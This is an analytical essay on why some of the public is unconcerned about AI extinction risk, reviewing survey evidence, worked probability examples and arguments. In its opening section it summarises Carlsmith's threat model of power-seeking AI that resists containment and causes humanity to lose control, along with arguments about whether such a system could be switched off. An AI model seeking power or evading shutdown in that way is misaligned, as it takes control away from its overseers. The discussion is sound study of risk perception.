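# Failure of imagination or disagreement on values: why some of the public is unconcerned about AI risk

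## What are the two explanations, and what evidence would tell them apart?

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Some researchers think that building it could lead to human extinction, or to a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The term existential risk covers both outcomes. Many people outside the field do not share this worry, and there are two competing explanations. One is that they have failed to imagine the danger, because they have never properly pictured such a technology arriving or going wrong. The other is that they understand the danger well enough but have different values from people who worry about it.

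*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two paths to catastrophe. In the first, people use AI to make something like a new pathogen, by malice or by accident. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people fail to stop them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the second path into six claims about the years up to 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building one that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power, because power helps with nearly any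 objective; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that such a system, unlike a leaking nuclear plant, would work against the people trying to contain it. In 2021 he put the chance of all six claims coming true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

A one in ten chance of losing everything within a lifetime seems to merit some alarm. Many people hear a version of this argument and remain unconcerned, though by September 2026 they were a minority in US polls.

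The phrase "failure of imagination" goes back to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. His 1962 chapter on bad predictions, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), reserved the phrase for cases where the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster will not admit that they might exist. Elsewhere, Clarke applied it to a British post office engineer who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The 9/11 Commission concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination". But its *Foresight-and Hindsight* chapter records that US aviation analysts had listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios in 1999 and judged it unlikely, so the 2001 attack was "imaginable, and imagined", while the threat "had not yet become compelling".

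### Pulling the explanations apart

So even the best-known failure of imagination was partly something else. The same is true of the public's lack of concern about AI, because dividing it into failures of imagination and disagreements on values groups together several different states of mind.

Someone who says that no machine will match human experts this century may have reasoned their way to that view, even if it sounds unimaginative. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 27% of them agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AI better at research than the best human scientists. The rest may have been wrong, but they had thought about AI. Capability disbelief is the belief that nobody will build advanced AI, or not for a long time, whether or not the person has given the matter any thought. It depends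 on the person's timeline, which is their estimate of when a given level of AI will exist.

Failure of imagination, the narrower explanation, means giving an outcome little probability or weight because one has not pictured it, rather than because one has considered and rejected it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, explored a psychological mechanism that could produce this, in which people judge the probability of an event by how easily instances come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008) retells one of their examples, in which most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because "rope" comes to mind faster than "park". Nobody can recall an instance of human extinction, so this shortcut could lead people to underestimate its probability. But it can also push estimates up, since people who have watched enough films can easily recall a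 robot uprising.

A person may also expect advanced AI soon, picture it in detail, and conclude that it would be harmless or that people would keep it under control. This safety judgement is a belief about facts and could turn out to be false, but it is easy to mistake for a value because it often comes with a cheerful attitude to technology. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI and find the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagree. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the debate, yet both treat extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and on whether humanity could recover from a failure. Across the whole debate on existential risk, values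 accounted for 11% of the root disagreements, against 40% for beliefs about cause and effect and 26% for forecasts. Podcast guests are not representative of the general public, so this does not settle what divides everyone else, but it does show that people who both want to avoid extinction can still disagree sharply about the risk.

People can also judge AI to be safe after careful thought. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one argument for this view, which they call the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at any of these points. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the checkpoints that come after the machine exists, because something that plans and persuades better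 than any human would probably get past them. Still, a person who accepts the argument has imagined the danger in some detail.

People differ in values if they would still disagree about how good or bad outcomes are, or about what to trade for what, even if they agreed on the facts. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) asks how much risk of extinction a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for explosive economic growth. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would give up a great deal to remove even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer to forgo the technology. The answer can change if well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer, because the potential gain is then large enough to justify the risk. Two planners could agree on every probability and still disagree over that assumption.

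A person can also believe in the danger and dread it as much as anyone, yet rank it well below the cost of housing. Surveys measure concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about AI. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind and how high people rank it against other issues, and it can stay low while concern is high. The distraction argument, another that Swoboda and colleagues examine, is about salience. According to this argument, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this, but a person can believe it without having any view on the probability of extinction.

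Capability disbelief and safety judgement are beliefs that keep a person calm about AI risk. Failure of imagination is a way that a person can come to hold either belief. Its opposite is a considered judgement, a view that a person keeps after learning the relevant facts and the best opposing arguments.

### The chain from belief to action

Anyone deciding whether to do something about advanced AI has to answer several questions, and one reassuring answer is enough to decide against acting. Four of the questions are about facts: whether anyone will build it, when, whether it would be dangerous, and whether people would fail to control it. How bad the outcome would be is a question of value. How the problem ranks against others that need money and attention is a question of both, since it also depends on what else is going wrong in the world and on whether effort would help.

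The factual links multiply. In the simplest version:

overall risk = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

Two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben, can arrive at the same overall risk of AI catastrophe for different reasons. Ann thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone builds advanced AI in her lifetime, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall risk is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds it, and a 1.25% chance of catastrophe if they do (perhaps a 25% chance that it does something dangerous, times a 5% chance that people then fail to stop it). His overall risk is 0.8 × 0.0125, also 1%. A pollster who asks only for the overall figure will record the same answer from both.

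Now suppose new evidence convinces both of them that someone will certainly build advanced AI. Ann's estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 50%, and Ben's from 1% to 1.25%. Each increase equals the probability the person had given to nobody building it, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if somebody does. That is 0.98 × 50%, or 49 percentage points, for Ann and 0.2 × 1.25%, or a quarter of a point, for Ben, so Ann's estimate rises nearly 200 times as much. If the evidence instead convinced both that advanced AI would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, Ann would stay at 1%, because she already believed that, while Ben would rise to 40%.

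A third person, Carla, might accept an 80% chance that the AI is built and a 50% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, which makes a 40% chance of catastrophe overall. She might still want to go ahead, because there is an equal 40% chance that it is built without catastrophe, which to her means an end to disease. Her disagreement is about values, and neither lesson changes her mind because the two outcomes stay equally likely.

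The arithmetic assumes that Ann's 50% stays the same when her other number changes, but the 50% might change too. She gave that figure for a machine she hardly believed in, and perhaps she was picturing a film villain. If everyday chatbots convince her that advanced AI is coming, she may start to picture something tamer and lower the 50%. Ben might raise his figure instead, because an early arrival leaves less time for safety research. Growiec and Prettner list this lack of time among the reasons why it is hard to keep AI's goals in line with human ones.

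Growiec and Prettner work with a finer version of the same sum. They write *p*₁ for the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within a given period, *p*₂ for the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, *p*₃ for the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and *p*₄ for the chance that goals which start out right cannot adapt when they later need correcting. This gives:

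p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Setting all four components to 50% produces a risk of 19%. Making arrival certain and setting the other three to 30%, 30% and 50% produces almost the same risk, 20%. If arrival becomes certain in the first case too, its risk doubles to 37.5%, while the second stays at 20% because it already assumes arrival. Growiec and Prettner also suggest 20% for arrival and 10% for each later step, which would reproduce the 0.38% estimate of a group of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. With those numbers, certain arrival would raise the risk only to 1.9%, so these forecasters would be more like Ben than Ann. However, all these component values are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations. They know of no study that has asked experts for the four numbers separately, and without them we can't tell whether someone is more like Ann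 or Ben.

### What each explanation predicts

Some people may be unconcerned about AI risk because they fail to imagine it, or because they disagree about values. The two explanations make different predictions about how these people will answer questions and what would change their minds.

| Explanation | Survey with a separate question for each link | News that advanced AI is near | Vivid scenario | Long debate |
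|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability disbelief | Late timelines, but as much danger as worried people see if someone builds it | Large rise in concern | Little change, unless it makes arrival credible | Movement if the evidence of progress persuades |
| Failure of imagination | Many "don't know" answers; estimates that shift with the wording | Small rise | Large rise, most of all in people new to the subject | Early movement that lasts |
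| Safety judgement | Ordinary timelines and low danger | Almost no change | Little change | Movement only on arguments about control; dispute over facts may persist |
| Value difference | Same probabilities as worried people, different trade-offs | Usually no change | Little change | Agreement on facts, continued dispute over what to do |
| Low salience | High concern, low ranking | Small rise in ranking | Brief rise in ranking | Higher ranking that fades afterwards |

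Real people will often fit two rows at once, and every column has its traps.

A survey only helps if it asks about each link in the reasoning separately. Field asked experts whether AI that outdoes the best scientists is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. Some of them may have had a distant date in mind, while others may have expected it sooner but thought that even problems ten years off can wait. Agreement could therefore reflect either doubt about the timeline or a judgement about priorities.

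A study that gives people timeline information should first check whether it changed their timelines. If people read that advanced AI is five years away and do not believe it, their unchanged concern is not evidence for or against capability disbelief. A shorter timeline should also make some people more concerned because of their values. Someone who cares a great deal about people alive today, and rather little about those born in 2150, has more at stake when the date moves closer. In the results, this person looks like Ann, even if they never doubted that someone would build advanced AI eventually.

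Results from vivid prompting are probably the hardest to interpret. A good scenario describes a mechanism, such as how an AI system gets hold of money or why nobody switches it off, so a reader who had never heard of the mechanism learns an argument as well as picturing the outcome. Researchers need a comparison text that makes the same points drily to separate the two effects. People judge events as more likely when they can easily picture them, so a large rise in a reader's risk estimate after a vivid story shows that the estimate depended on having a picture, but not that the earlier estimate was the mistaken one. If the rise has gone a month later, the story probably caused only a passing scare.

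Long debate comes closest to a test for considered judgements, but the disagreement that remains afterwards is not necessarily about values. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked through their differences over months and hardly converged, although they disagreed mostly about forecasts and causal models. People show a difference in values when they come to agree on the probabilities and still want different things done.

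### Correlations, stated reasons and experiments

The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation between what people know or believe and how worried they are. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival, were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, which would favour something like a failure of imagination.

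But the causation could run the other way, since someone who has decided that the risk is overblown has little reason to read up on it. A third factor could also produce both. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge, and people who choose that career know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. Correlations in the general public have the same problem. If people with late timelines turn out to be less concerned, their timelines may explain their lack of concern, or a general distrust of hype may explain both.

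Asking people for their reasons seems more direct and turns up objections that no researcher would have thought to list, but people often do not know what caused their opinions. When asked to explain a gut reaction, they give a reason that sounds good, and they may believe it. Somebody who says "we could always switch it off" may have made a judgement about safety, or may have felt nothing when the subject came up and given the first respectable explanation they thought of. One check is to answer the objection. If the person accepts the answer but stays just as calm for a different reason, the original reason probably contributed little to their calm, or at least was not its only cause.

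People also leave out reasons they consider too obvious to mention. In the podcast interviews, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unspoken, compared with under 10% of their factual claims, so a simple tally of stated reasons would tend to undercount values. Koçak and colleagues had language models fill in the missing premises by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent, and they caution that the reasoning people express may not match the private reasoning that produced their opinion.

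A randomised framing experiment avoids part of this problem. Researchers assign people at random to read different descriptions of the same subject, then compare their answers. Because the groups start out alike on average in knowledge, temperament and distrust of hype, a later difference in concern beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. But researchers randomise the text rather than the belief, and one text can change several beliefs. An article on short timelines may also make AI sound more powerful and therefore more dangerous, so a useful experiment measures beliefs about timelines and danger separately, as well as concern, and ideally compares texts that each target one link.

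Field's survey included an experiment of this sort, and its result doesn't fit easily with the correlation. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article on AI that did not mention existential risk. If experts were unconcerned because they didn't know the literature, the warnings should have changed their views more than the article did, but Field found no clear effect. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, so anything short of a large effect would have been hard to detect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also does little to make up for years of not having read the literature.

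Many studies of longer exposure use a weaker design, which puts the same questions to the same people before and after an experience, usually with no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this design with the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The design can show whether answers changed, and whether they changed more in people who were new to the subject, as we would expect if a failure of imagination explained their lack of concern. But without a second audience that heard a different talk, it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same questions twice in one evening and of being in a room full of people who had chosen to come.

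## How many people are unconcerned, and does concern make AI a priority?

About a quarter of American adults are unconcerned that AI might threaten human survival. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 73% said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

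Only about 2% gave no answer to the question about human extinction, while 13% in the same survey had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives. People can nearly always say how they feel, but weighing harm against good requires some thought about the subject. So both the 73% and the 25% probably include people who had never thought about the subject before they were asked.

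Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults about the size of the risk in an online survey for the news site Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so gave another answer or none, so the unconcerned made up between 22% and 37% of the sample, depending on how many of that group are counted as unconcerned. A third September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though such harm could be far less severe than extinction.

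The Quinnipiac and Politico questions identify slightly different groups of people. Carla, from the earlier example, puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and wants to go ahead anyway. She would tell Public First that the risk was significant, but she might tell Quinnipiac that she was not so concerned. Ann and Ben, at 1% each, would both tell Public First that the risk was very small. The 22% who see little risk therefore don't include people like Carla.

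The concerned majority don't all worry about the same danger. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A person could be very concerned about terrorists using AI and still find the idea of an AI takeover absurd.

The unconcerned lean somewhat Republican. In the Politico poll, also reported by The Express Tribune, 60% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, against 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The political gap seems to be new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives were about as worried as liberals in 2023, and their values presumably haven't changed much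 since, so a fixed difference in values between the two groups can't explain the gap by itself.

### How concern has changed, and where

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed about the same since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The "more excited" share halved between 2021 and 2026, from 18% to 9%.

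Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a definition that described AI programs as learning human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. This makes AI sound fairly harmless, so comparisons that start in 2021 are slightly unreliable. The definition doesn't affect the plateau since 2023. That plateau is odd, because the balance of concern and excitement stayed the same over three years in which AI became far more capable.

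Pew's question, however, covers every reason for disliking AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that concern among young adults has kept rising, and they link it to fear of losing jobs. Someone who fears for her job but never thinks about extinction counts as concerned. Fear of extinction could therefore have risen since 2023 even though overall concern stayed flat, and the YouGov figures for liberals suggest that it did.

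People may also have been more nervous than usual when they were polled in September 2026. Landymore describes a researcher quitting the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of several AI companies calling for a slowdown, all within days of the Politico poll. But Quinnipiac found almost no change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (55% then, 53% in September), so the news had not made people more negative about AI in general.

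Americans are gloomier about AI than most of the world. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, people in the US, Canada, Australia and Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 2026). Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a Gallup study, which found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users. The unconcerned are probably more than a quarter of people worldwide, but we can't get a global figure from these rankings because nervousness about jobs and disinformation is not the same as fear of extinction.

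The Gallup pattern also counts against the idea that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. YouGov found the same pattern within the US in 2023. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. We would expect this if using AI makes its dangers easier to picture. But the heavy users of 2023 may simply have been people who read a lot about AI, including the warnings.

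### What different questions measure

The size of the unconcerned group depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, noted that people could take "how concerned are you?" as a question about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. For example, most homeowners would say they are concerned about a house fire because it would be dreadful, even though they think it very unlikely and don't feel anxious about it.

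In April 2023 Rethink Priorities tried to separate these meanings in a survey of 2,444 American adults. A YouGov poll had recently found 46% concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities asked instead how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society, and 72% said only a little or not at all. In answer to a separate question, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty.

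YouGov set no time limit in its own question about likelihood, and 44% of respondents called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely. Some of the difference must come from the missing deadline, and some from the vagueness of "somewhat likely". In the same poll, 25% of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, so some people evidently use the phrase to mean little more than "possible".

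Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is weaker still. Roser takes the 73% to be people who believe there is a risk, which is fair, but that would include someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand. When YouGov asked in March 2026 how concerned people were that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Because AI is a technology, this question should logically have produced at least as much concern as one about AI. The two polls were six months apart, so news in between may explain some of the difference. However, YouGov's September figures for liberals and conservatives, which come from a question about AI, are also well below 73%.

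The share of people who express concern falls further when a question asks them to commit to a high probability. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found in October 2026 that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 73% who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% who saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Early that summer, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll by the American magazine The Argument, found that 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

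These pollsters all mentioned AI in their questions. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, without offering any suggestions. Of these adults, 58% listed climate change, 42% listed nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% listed AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had earlier used the same method and found that 7% of respondents in the US and 11% in the Netherlands listed AI.

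In 2023, YouGov gave British people a list of threats and let them choose up to three, and 17% picked AI. Among people who wrote their own answers, AI's share was almost half lower. They mostly filled all three spaces, whereas people choosing from the list seem to have picked about two each, so every threat's share should have been higher without a list. Climate change's share was, at 58% compared with 38%. Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons for AI's lower share. People may find the risk plausible but not think of it until somebody mentions it, which is close to a failure of imagination in the narrow sense, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The second reason has probably weakened since 2024, because heads of AI companies now give the same warning in public, and the first may have too.

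Poll results depend on sampling as well as wording. Roser leaves out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys for money. It weighted the answers to match the population, which corrects for things like age but not for whatever makes people join such a site.

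| What people had to say | Poll | Share who said it |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico poll, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | ABC News, October 2026 | 33% |
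| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May and June 2026 (registered voters) | 27% |
| At least a fair amount of worry about AI in daily life | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 28% |
| Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| The same, within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| AI named, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction | Rethink Priorities, summer 2024 (Britain) | 9% |

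The dates in the table differ too much to rank all the results on a single scale, but the 2026 results alone range from 73% down to 27%. Not everyone outside the 27% is unconcerned, since many of them think extinction is unlikely but still worry about it. The 73% also shouldn't be read as the share of people who expect a catastrophe.

### Believing in the danger without ranking it

The Argument also asked its 3,008 registered voters, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, to choose their two top issues, and only 6% chose AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. These three figures are enough to work out how often believers and everyone else rank AI highly:

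believers who rank AI: 27% − 25% = 2% of all voters, and 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% of believers

others who rank AI: 6% − 2% = 4% of all voters, and 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% of the others

About one in fourteen voters who believe AI will probably end humanity rank it among the top issues, compared with about one in eighteen of those who don't think extinction is likely. This belief seems to make almost no difference to whether voters prioritize AI.

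The comparison is unreliable because the 2% is a small difference between two rounded numbers. If each published figure is off by up to half a point, the true value could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. At 1%, only about 4% of believers would rank AI highly, compared with 6% or 7% of other voters. At 3%, about 11% of believers would, compared with 3% to 5% of other voters. Believers might therefore be about three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly, or only about half as likely. Even at 3%, though, about 89% of believers did not rank AI highly.

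The headline's "don't care" is too strong. Voters could choose only two issues, so someone who cares about AI may have left it out because rent and healthcare mattered more to them. The figures also don't show why anyone chose AI. Some of the 6% may have been thinking about their jobs or a nearby data centre, in which case even fewer voters made AI a priority because of extinction risk.

The Argument ran its poll before September's warnings, but later polls suggest that voters' order of priorities stayed the same. Just before the midterm elections of 3 November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that Gallup found the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran to be the top priorities.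 On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues.

Yet the public supports action on AI by large margins when pollsters ask about it directly. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But people can call every item on a list important, and they only have to choose between the items when asked to rank them.

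Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see the effects in their own lives. The 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities gives this some support. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it day to day, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job may be easier to imagine than the end of humanity, even for people who believe that the end might come. If so, imagination can fail at a later stage than people usually assume, when someone already accepts the probability of extinction but isn't moved by it. However, Rethink Priorities points out that expecting "more harm than good" may just cover every complaint about AI, which would produce a stronger link regardless of what people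 can imagine.

Some people may give AI low priority because they think the danger is far off, and this explanation may be just as good. In 2023, 22% of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years, but only 9% within ten. Assuming that people answered consistently, more than half of the 22% did not think it that likely within ten years. A voter with that view can put grocery prices first in a midterm election without contradicting herself, particularly if she thinks there will be time to deal with AI later.

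Voters may also think their vote cannot affect AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the story in Fortune, brought up the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Ipsos finds that neither the Democrats nor the Republicans have a significant advantage on AI, so even a voter who dreads extinction may not know which candidate to support on that basis. Her low ranking of AI as a priority would then reflect a belief about politics rather than a lack of fear.

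People also believe in other dangers without making them a priority. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, a much larger share than for AI, yet in elections voters still care most about the economy. People seem able to live for decades with a danger they believe in, as long as nothing makes it more immediate.

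## Do unconcerned people doubt that advanced AI is coming?

The simplest reason to be unconcerned about advanced AI is doubting that it is coming. If such doubt explained most of the public's lack of concern, pollsters would find many people who expect advanced AI late or never. They do, but only when they ask certain questions. Answers to other questions suggest that Americans expect it sooner than most experts do.

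The shortest timelines come from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, it asked 1,099 American adults how many years away they thought three kinds of AI were. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports median answers of two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. At the end of 2023, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032. The 2,778 AI researchers in another 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

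The medians leave out everyone who answered "never", so they make the public seem more likely to expect advanced AI than it is. The Sentience Institute also chose not to define its terms, so respondents had to guess what they meant. Researchers usually take AGI to mean something close to human level, so it is odd to expect it three years before human-level AI. Some respondents may have thought "general" meant an AI that can do a bit of everything, which is roughly true of ChatGPT.

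The same project also asked about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, and the share of people who ruled it out varied with how the question was asked. When Anthis and colleagues asked how many years it would take, 10% said that AI would never be sentient. When they asked whether it ever could be, and offered "not sure" as an answer, 24% said no and 38% were not sure. Many people who answer "five years" probably have no firm view.

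Americans had short timelines even before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey about machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The public put a 54% chance on this happening within ten years, and an even chance on it happening by 2026. In 2023, the median estimate for human-level AI in the AIMS survey was 2028. The two surveys were worded differently, but they show no sign that ChatGPT brought the expected date forward. Short timelines also didn't make people especially worried at first, since only 37% told Pew in 2021 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

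### Why the share of disbelievers varies so much

Swedes appear to be far more sceptical. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 replied. Of those who answered the question, 72% said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of job as well as humans, and only 13% expected this within ten years. Similarly, 66% said AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control.

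Both questions made people choose between "will" and "will not", with no option to express doubt. "All types of job" is also a very demanding standard, because a single exception, such as priests or midwives, justifies answering "will not". AI researchers, too, give inconsistent answers to questions worded this way. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that researchers put a 50% chance on AI doing every *task* by 2047, but the same chance on it automating every *occupation* only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

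The Swedish question about superintelligence has a different problem, because it combines two beliefs: that superintelligence will arrive and that people won't be able to control it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy must answer "will not", and so must someone who expects it within ten years but trusts people to control it. Ann and Ben, the two hypothetical people who reached the same low risk by different routes, would again give the same answer. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected machines able to do every job (28%), so at least one in twenty must have believed in the first without the second. Those people evidently didn't consider superintelligence the harder achievement.

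YouGov asks Britons to choose between statements about robots. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports that in October 2023, 50% said robots would be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans, 19% said they would not, and 18% didn't know. The real difference between Britons and Swedes is probably much smaller than the gap between 19% and 72%. The British question was about intelligence rather than jobs, and people could answer that they didn't know. YouGov has given Americans the same choice twice a year since 2021, and Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) gives the full wording. One option is that *most robots* are already more intelligent than humans. Even someone very impressed by chatbots might reject it if they took "robots" to include machines like robot vacuum cleaners.

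YouGov has also asked Americans how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people". In April 2023, 57% of 20,810 adults apparently called this likely. YouGov (2024) found that 44% did, while a further 14% said AI was already more intelligent. Some people had presumably moved from "likely" to "already", so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that disbelief grew. On a similar question, Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier.

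The most puzzling answers come from an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo. According to Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". In the same poll, 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. These shares add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of the sample called both outcomes likely.

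The two beliefs are compatible if AI matches human intelligence but never exceeds it. A likelier explanation is that many people take "human intelligence" to include things like understanding, feeling or wisdom, as well as the ability to do tasks. The argument for existential risk doesn't depend on any of these extra qualities. Carlsmith's first claim is only about what AI will be able to do. A person can accept it and still tell a pollster that no machine will ever be as intelligent as a human, so the "never surpass" answer is a poor measure of whether people doubt AI's future capabilities.

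By July 2026, many Americans thought AI could already think at least as well as the average person. When YouGov asked them to compare the two, 33% said AI thinks better, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. They were almost evenly split on whether AI thinks better or worse than the average college professor.

| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% chance within 10 years |
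| Anthis and colleagues, US, 2023 | "Human-level AI", undefined | Median of 5 years, leaving out "never" |
| TruePublica, Britain, 2023 | Robots with higher intelligence than humans | 50% will happen, 19% the opposite |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Machines that do all types of job as well as humans | 28% will happen, 72% never |
| YouGov, US, 2024 | AI eventually more intelligent than people | 44% likely, 14% already |
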